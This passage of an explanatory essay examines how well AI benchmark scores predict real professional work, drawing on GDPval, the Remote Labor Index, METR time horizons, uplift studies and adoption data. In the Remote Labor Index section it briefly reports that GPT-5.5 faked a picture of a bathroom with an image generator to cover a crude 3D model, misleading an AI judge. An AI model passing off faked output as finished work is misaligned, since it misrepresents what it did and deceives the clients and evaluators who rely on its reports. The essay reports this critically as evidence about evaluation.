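Neither the models' abilities nor the benchmarks' difficulties are known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together, along with the slopes, by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The published index uses newer data and a different scale, which Epoch AI fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a value.

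Ho and colleagues estimated a single ability number for each model, which reproduces the scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But they had estimated the abilities from these same scores, so a fairer test is a measure they had left out. They chose METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Estimated ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark.

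This is good evidence that scores carry over from one set of tests to another. But time horizons and benchmark scores have both risen steadily for years, so they could agree this well only because newer models do better on both.

### Better models or just newer ones?

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because newer models tend to do better on both, just as schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Epoch AI warns about this and gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5. Models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test.

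A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each of two tests measures general ability plus something specific to that test. If *V* is the variance in ability among the models and *S* is the variance of the specific part, the correlation between the tests is

*V* / (*V* + *S*).

Suppose models' scores on two tests vary partly because of general ability, with variance *V*, and partly for reasons specific to each test, with variance *S*. If *S* is 1 and *V* is 9, as it might be for models released over many years, the tests correlate at 0.9. Among models released in the same season, *V* might be only 1, and the correlation drops to 0.5. A buyer usually chooses among recent models, so the lower figure is the relevant one. This may partly explain why LegalBench was such a poor guide to how ten large models handled Harvey's long legal assignments.

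In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried to remove a similar influence, model size. The thesis used scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from logic puzzles to sarcasm detection. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the agreement.

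Kearns also proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects several abilities, the abilities affect the scores, and each task adds its own error. In this model, the dominant factor was replaced by two of similar importance, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Kearns presents this as the removal of a factor that had mostly stood in for size. But the model's other innovation, an S-shaped link between ability and scores, seems to have made the difference, because a version that kept this link and left size out found nearly the same two factors, with 41% and 37%. The new model also predicted held-out tasks somewhat better than an existing method, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

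Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension in scores on newer benchmarks. The largest component accounted for about half the variation in scores, and models that scored high on it did well nearly everywhere. A second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and relatively bad at vision and advanced math. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

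Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all and developers have enough money to do it.

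The two explanations make different predictions about tasks outside the benchmarks. In a deep world, a high overall score is a reason to expect good work even on a task that no developer has thought about, while in a contingent world it is a reason to expect good work only where developers have invested. Claudiness is slight evidence for the second view, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models equally strong at math. An unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for would be a better test, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

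### Do benchmarks of paid work measure something different?

Zhu asked whether benchmarks designed to resemble paid work measure anything beyond the general ability that academic tests already capture. The data came from Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many companies in the same way. On July 6, 2026, its leaderboard had enough scores on 12 benchmarks for 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Only 96 had scores on all 12, and the main results come from those.

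Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval (tasks from paid occupations), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming), and two τ-Bench tests (agents dealing with simulated customers). The other eight tested things like academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic ones correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other.

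Zhu wrote down the predictions and the thresholds for success before starting the analysis:

| Prediction | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variation | 74.5%, met |
| That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505, met |
| Adjusting for release date weakens it | A drop of at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor after the adjustment | None found, not met |
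| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A gain clearly above zero, and on most of the four | Met with linear methods |

To adjust for release date, Zhu subtracted from each score the value predicted by the date alone. The dominant factor's share then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That is a drop of about 15 points, but the margin of error runs from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

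The adjustment also doesn't distinguish real ability from apparent ability. Newer models may rank higher on everything because they are better at everything, and the adjustment removes that progress too. It is most useful for comparing models of about the same age, because age can't explain the differences between them.

The result for the economic factor depends on a standard check that compares the data with random numbers. The first dimension accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variation (one per benchmark), far more than the 1.79 that random data might produce. The second accounted for less than random data would, so the check kept only one factor. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the economic benchmarks grouped together. With only 96 configurations, the check could easily miss a small but real economic factor, so its result is weak evidence that none exists.

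For the last prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 81%, reducing the squared error by about a sixth. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth, τ²-Bench.

The factors predicted better than the single average only with linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With methods based on decision trees, the average did better. The linear methods were more accurate overall, which is a reason to prefer them, but Zhu had not chosen a method in advance. The factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, on average by slightly more than for the economic ones. The gain therefore suggests that any single number loses some detail, not that economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability.

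The 77% figure doesn't measure how well academic tests alone would predict economic ones, because whenever Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the 11 predictors. Hiding all four at once would be more informative. GDPval is also a benchmark itself, so even predicting its scores perfectly wouldn't establish that benchmark scores predict performance on tasks outside benchmarks.

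### From an overall ranking to a single task

A ranking can be reliable overall but still predict performance on a particular task poorly. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) calculated how closely an agent's success on one task in a benchmark correlates with its success on another. The average correlation was 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web-browsing tasks.

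Such weak correlations are compatible with strong agreement between whole benchmarks, because the peculiarities of individual tasks average out. If tasks correlate at *r* on average, two similar benchmarks with *n* tasks each will correlate at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If two benchmarks have 300 tasks each and the average correlation between tasks is *r* = 0.03, the expected correlation between their scores is 0.90. The benchmarks could therefore rank agents very similarly even if success on one task barely predicted success on another.

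Some of the weakness is noise, since most of these agents tried each task only once and were scored only as pass or fail. Still, the calculation shows that an overall ranking is useful to a company that will give a model thousands of varied jobs, because it can expect the peculiarities to average out too. Someone who needs a model for one recurring job, such as checking a certain kind of invoice, can't rely on that averaging and would learn more by trying a few models on the job.

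### The order of models and the level of their scores

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that claims such as "model A is better than model B" are more reliable than claims such as "model A gets 83% right". ImageNet is a benchmark in which a program names what a photograph shows. By 2019, researchers had been tuning programs on the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that some of the apparent progress was not real.

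Recht and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 photographs, following the original test's procedure as closely as they could. They took images from the same website and a similar period, and gave the labelers the same instructions. Every program did worse on the new test, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs' ranking hardly changed.

| Program | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
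|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The newest programs lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older programs did. They should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted the programs to the old images. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the programs scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

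Someone who used the old test to pick the best program would have chosen well, but comparing 83% with a fixed human score would have been much less reliable, because a slightly different choice of photographs could have moved the program's score by more than ten points. Comparing a model's score on a bar or medical exam with a fixed human score has the same problem, unless a harder edition would lower human scores just as much.

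Ndzomga found a similar contrast for AI agents. A subset of a benchmark's tasks predicted the agents' order on the whole benchmark with a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96, even for agents built on unfamiliar software. In the worst case, the predicted order was right for 90% of pairs of agents. Predictions of the scores were much less stable, accounting for 90% of the variation under easy conditions but only 65% for unfamiliar software and 54% when the agents to be predicted were a random fifth of the total. Some agreement was inevitable because the selected tasks were part of the benchmark.

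Combining many benchmarks into one score does not make the level of the combined score meaningful. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances between models on Epoch AI's index come largely from the choice of the logistic curve. On that curve, with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of ability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well and give different distances, though the broad order of the models would stay the same. We can therefore conclude from the index that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, but claiming that it is "twice as far ahead" as some other model requires an assumption that the scores can't confirm.

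In *Compass and certificate* (2026), Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group at Stanford, compares a benchmark to a compass when developers use it to see whether they are moving in the right direction, and to a certificate when someone uses the score to decide that a system is good enough to deploy. Checking direction only requires the benchmark to put models in the right order, but a deployment decision requires a score level that means something in the setting where people will use the system. Koyejo thinks this distinction explains why defenders and critics of benchmarks so often talk past each other.

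The consequences of a mistake also depend on how a score is used. A developer who relies on a misleading score to guide development wastes a training run. If a hospital or a regulator accepts a misleading score as proof of competence, the people harmed had no part in the decision. Headlines about GPT-4's bar exam treated the score as proof of competence, while most of the evidence that scores correlate supports using them to guide development. Koyejo adds that the ImageNet result proves only that a ranking of models can hold up, not that it always will.

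### When the order breaks down

Preparing models for a type of test can change how they rank. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions would do better on MMLU even if none of the questions came from MMLU. They don't regard this as cheating, but it makes comparisons unfair if some developers do much more of it than others.

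Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 open models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. After this training, the older and newer models' scores no longer differed significantly.

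Memorization of the questions probably doesn't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. Researchers usually score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but a large one appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. The lead on MMLU also disappeared when the team removed the list of options. For a given amount of computing power, the newer models were better at multiple choice but not clearly more knowledgeable.

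The extra training also changed the rankings. Among the 56 models, the average move was 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and the largest moves were 16 and 21 places. The ranking after equal preparation is more useful to a company that plans to train a model further on its own data. Someone who wants help with math homework should still use the original ranking, because practice on math problems makes a model better at it.

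This finding may also help explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together. If every new model gets practice on all the popular types of test, its scores will go up on all of them, and a factor analysis will find a dominant factor that tracks release date. The correlation would then depend on this shared practice rather than on a general ability. The study covers fairly small models up to 2024, so it doesn't show how much of the correlation in current models' scores has this cause.

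Rankings can also fail when the competitors are close and the test is small. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a fall 2025 competition to build agents for industrial maintenance, such as finding faults in cooling equipment. Teams worked on how the agents planned their work in one track and how they carried out a fixed plan in the other. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organizers later tested the best entries on 11 hidden ones involving other kinds of equipment.

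| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The planning results resembled those on ImageNet, with lower scores but roughly the same order. In execution, the average score held up, but the order changed. One team that led on the public scenarios fell from 8 of 11 to 5, while two others rose from 5 to 7.

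Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 13 teams, since the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.45. Chance alone could also produce changes like these. An agent that succeeds in 55% of scenarios will typically score one or two above or below its expected total out of 11, so a team with 5 may be as good as a team with 7. The organizers also chose each team's best public attempt, which favored lucky attempts.

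All the teams had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so their systems lacked the large differences in ability that keep the rankings on most leaderboards consistent. The result is a good reason to distrust the top places on a small leaderboard of similar systems, but it is not evidence against ranking different models by their scores on large benchmarks. When systems are similar, even the scoring formula can decide the winner. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights for the parts of the final score, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

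## Have higher scores gone together with more useful paid work?

Defenders of benchmarks often reply that models have become more useful in practice as their scores have risen, and for self-contained assignments they are right. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the share of complete freelance projects that the best model could deliver at a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. But a model's score on one test of paid work is a poor predictor of its score on another, and there is much less evidence from people's actual jobs than from tests that imitate them.

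### GDPval's comparison with professionals

OpenAI built GDPval, named after gross domestic product, to test models on the kind of work people do for a salary. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote in Excel that meets international health standards. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

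Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the human's work with the model's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. The headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

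OpenAI did not report a comparable figure for its later GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, but it compares models only with one another, not with people.

The official method counts ties as successes, which inflates the models' scores. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so its official score is 74%, but it falls to 67% if a tie counts as half a win. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%, so its score falls from 71% to about 60%. Counting ties as half wins therefore widens the gap between the two from 3 percentage points to about 7.

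Appearance also affects win rates. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to check its files and layouts, and made a few technical improvements. The squares disappeared, and the prompt raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points. Clients would care about the squares too, but the higher win rate did not reflect any new knowledge of accounting or nursing. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and only 14% on plain text. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since different occupations use different kinds of files.

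GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Each request contains all the context the model needs, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, private personal data, a company's own software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models less context, the models performed worse.

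### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected finished work from freelancers on Upwork, along with the client's brief and files. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, there are 240 projects in 23 fields, which together represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, while the averages are 29 hours and $600, so a minority of large projects account for much of the total. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

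Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider the model's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5.

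Not all of this increase comes from better models. Brand and Burnham note that the first evaluations had a one-hour limit and little suitable software. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend $150 per project and the other two $50, because it costs more to run. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore doesn't measure how fast the models themselves are improving, although someone who only wants the work done has no reason to separate the model from its tools.

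The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge was far too lenient on newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude and shapeless. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so here too the ranking was more reliable than the scores themselves.

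In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks drawn from paid occupations, but they differ mainly in the kind of work. The Remote Labor Index needs results that evaluators can see or hear, so many of its projects are in design, video and architecture, where models are weak. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Neither score is an estimate of how much paid work AI can do.

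The freelance projects are more complete than GDPval's tasks, but they still leave out dealing with clients. A freelancer usually has to find clients, clarify what they want, and revise the work when they change their minds.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model itself usually works much faster than people do.

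To find the horizon, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, has the model attempt it several times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(slope × log₂(horizon / task length)),

where σ is the same logistic function as in Epoch AI's index. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. Suppose that a model has a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and that the slope is 0.6. Its chance of success is then 96% on a one-hour task, 80% on an eight-hour task and 23% on a task of 160 hours. Even with a horizon of a week, it fails one day-long task in five.

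Real results are less smooth than this curve. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an employer who knows which tasks are in the first third, such a model is much better than one that succeeds at random on half of its attempts.

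METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that AI models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

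The longest horizons are also the least certain. In January 2026, METR's collection had 228 tasks. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake had reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the January tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them.

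A steady doubling time for AI time horizons does not have to mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

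METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours does not mean a model can do a day's work. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times are new to the task, like a new employee or an outside contractor, and someone who knew the project would often be faster. The models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests alone.

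Time horizons also fail to predict results on the Remote Labor Index. A model with the 40-hour horizon in the example above should complete about three-quarters of tasks that take 11.5 hours, but Fable 5 completed only 15.8% of freelance projects with that median length. Its horizon may be shorter than 40 hours, but that would not explain why models did no worse on longer projects. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

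| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Finished freelance projects | Mostly software and related fields |
| Who judges | Professionals | Human evaluators | Mostly automatic tests |
| Earlier result (2025) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% | About 2 hours (GPT-5) |
| Latest result | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |
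| Missing from the job | Finding out what is needed, colleagues, company software | Talking with the client, revisions | Knowledge of the project, work without a clear test of success |

### Work that is hard to check

The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on code and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

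The writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies, all at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index. There may also be some real requests that nobody could complete, which would shorten the internal horizons, but such requests would have to be very common to explain a factor of 30.

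Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of general ability. Epoch AI is a small organization with unusual work, but its staff know what the job requires, and the tasks had no answer key, so the requests could be vague.

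### People who use AI at work

All of these tests measure what a model can do alone. Two uplift studies of other occupations measured what people gained from using one. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of 18 tasks, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. On another assignment, which the researchers designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

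*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. New and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The company began using the assistant before GPT-4 existed, so a model did not need a high bar exam score to be useful in a real job.

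In a newer study of live work, Epoch AI analyzed 7,524 changes that OpenAI's staff and outside contributors merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The project accepted all of these changes, unlike many of the fixes in METR's merge study. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimated hours per day for each of 41 core contributors.

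| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unassisted work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, contributors were producing more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work on about one working day in 12. The 2.0% in the first row represents only two days, so the later quarters of 2025 are a better starting point, and the increase looks steeper from there.

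The figures depend heavily on the AI judges' estimates. For the typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the judges had estimated half the true hours, the share of days above 24 hours would rise from 8.2% to 25.1%. But the same judges rated the work from every quarter, so a constant error could not have produced the upward trend by itself.

Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. Suppose an engineer would have written a simple tool by hand in six hours, but with AI she makes an elaborate version that would have taken 30. The study counts 30 hours, although she would never have spent that long on the tool. The elaborate version may not be worth much more to users than the simple one. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, so the trend is consistent with a growing benefit but doesn't prove one. And people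 who build a coding agent are among the most likely to use it well.

### Tasks that AI could speed up but rarely does

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use AI models for most of the tasks the models are good at. They used EconEvals, a set of evaluations that covers all 1,016 occupations in the US Labor Department's database. AI models wrote most of the test questions and graded the answers. The researchers estimate that the questions cost less than $1,000 in total to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

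EconEvals compared its rankings of models with GDPval's for the 43 occupations that both benchmarks cover. The rank correlation averaged 0.67 in an evaluation of ten models, close to the 0.68 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. In most comparisons, EconEvals predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. Scores on almost all benchmarks rise together, so a correlation of 0.67 alone does not show that the EconEvals questions measure anything specific to an occupation. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only ten models. All were inexpensive or older, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

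Wan and colleagues also estimated how much time models could save. They had a language model play a worker, divide a task into steps, and estimate how long each step takes with and without a chatbot. By this method, models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. An older method, which assumes a list of AI abilities and doesn't go through the steps, gives 68.7%, and neither figure is based on timing real workers.

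They then compared the estimates with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Of the 7,159 tasks with predicted savings of at least a quarter, 5,681 (79.4%) had little or no recorded use. Still, noticeable use was more common among tasks with large predicted savings (about 21%) than among the others (about 5%).

Low use has several possible explanations other than lack of ability:

- *Closed systems.* A chatbot could write a message to the next party on a restaurant's waiting list, but the host gains nothing if it can't see the list or send the message.
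- *Privacy.* An employer may forbid staff to paste medical or financial records into a chatbot, however well it would handle them.
- *Slow adoption.* Architects could have a model check a payment schedule against inspection reports, but a firm first has to decide who will do this and who is responsible for mistakes.

Closed systems and privacy mostly explain why the simulation predicted small savings for some tasks. For the 5,681 tasks with large predicted savings, the simulation already accounted for such obstacles, and Wan and colleagues attribute the low use to slow adoption.

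Part of the gap may also come from how use was measured. A task counted as used only if it made up at least 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude's website. If traffic were spread evenly over the database's 18,796 tasks, each would get about 0.0053%, so a task from a small occupation could fall below the threshold even if everyone in that occupation used Claude. Use of ChatGPT doesn't appear in the data. But some workers may have tried a model and stopped because it didn't save them time.

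### Narayanan and Kapoor's later position

Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed their criticism of exam scores into a broader view of how AI will affect the economy. They now distinguish what a model can do from how reliably it does it and how quickly people and organizations put it to use. Progress on the first does not guarantee equal progress on the other two. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saw no large gains until decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around electricity.

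On this view, a model might draft excellent contracts in 2026 while law firms take another ten years to change how they train, bill and supervise. Adoption should be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators will demand evidence of reliability that a benchmark score can't provide. Kapoor still thinks more realistic tests are worthwhile. Newsroom America reports that, commenting on METR's November update, he welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

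The first reply is that people are adopting AI unusually fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had already responded to a similar figure, that about 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024. They pointed out that people used it so infrequently that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of people who have tried a chatbot can rise quickly because it costs little and needs no new equipment. The amount of work people do with it is a better measure of economic effect, but the working-hours estimate is now more than two years old. Among the Codex contributors, at least, use seems to have become much more intensive since then.

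Others argue that the important effects could come before law firms and hospitals adopt AI. AI companies can use their own models at once, and if those models speed up AI research, better and more reliable ones will follow sooner. In November 2026, METR reported that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, although the published study was heavily redacted. Electric motors did not help to design better electric motors nearly as much, so the historical comparison may be misleading. This argument gives a reason to expect faster progress in ability, but other organizations would still have to check the models, buy them and reorganize, unless the new models can do that as well.

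Forecasts of AI's economic effect remain far apart. Wan and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add between 0.9% and 1.6% to GDP over a decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI could make the economy grow by 10% to 20% a year. Ten years of 10% growth would make the economy about 2.6 times as large. Scores on exams or even on GDPval can't settle this disagreement, because much of it is about what happens after a model can do a task.

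### "Far-fetched" in 2023, and now

In March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals far-fetched. Their judgment has held up for ChatGPT as it was then. Even GPT-4 improved law students' work only slightly, and no trial found that GPT-4 could run a practice.

The remark was much too pessimistic about what later models would be able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. Solving open problems is the core of a research mathematician's job, and a model can't do it by remembering the answer, because nobody had written the answer down. This also counts against the suspicion that models mainly recall what they have read, at least for the strongest models in mathematics.

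Mathematics is a favorable case for AI, however, because a proof is either valid or not, a computer can often check it, and the problem rarely depends on what a particular client wants. Many professionals spend much of their time on work without these advantages. The models that solve research problems still fall below Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and even in the best freelance result so far, a client would reject five out of six projects. A model can therefore replace a professional on some of the hardest tasks in a field before it can take over an ordinary job.

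## What evidence would justify a claim about professional ability?

A test score supports a claim about a job only as far as other evidence connects the score to performance in that job. If a mistake would do little harm, a short trial may be enough evidence. A claim that a model can safely decide how soon patients need care requires much more, and an exam score supplies only a small part of it.

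### From a measurement to a claim

To check such claims, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Measurement to Meaning* that whoever makes a claim should state it exactly, say what researchers measured, and list the evidence that links the two. Like Messick, they judge the validity of the conclusion, not of the test.

A model's success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, is decent evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test.

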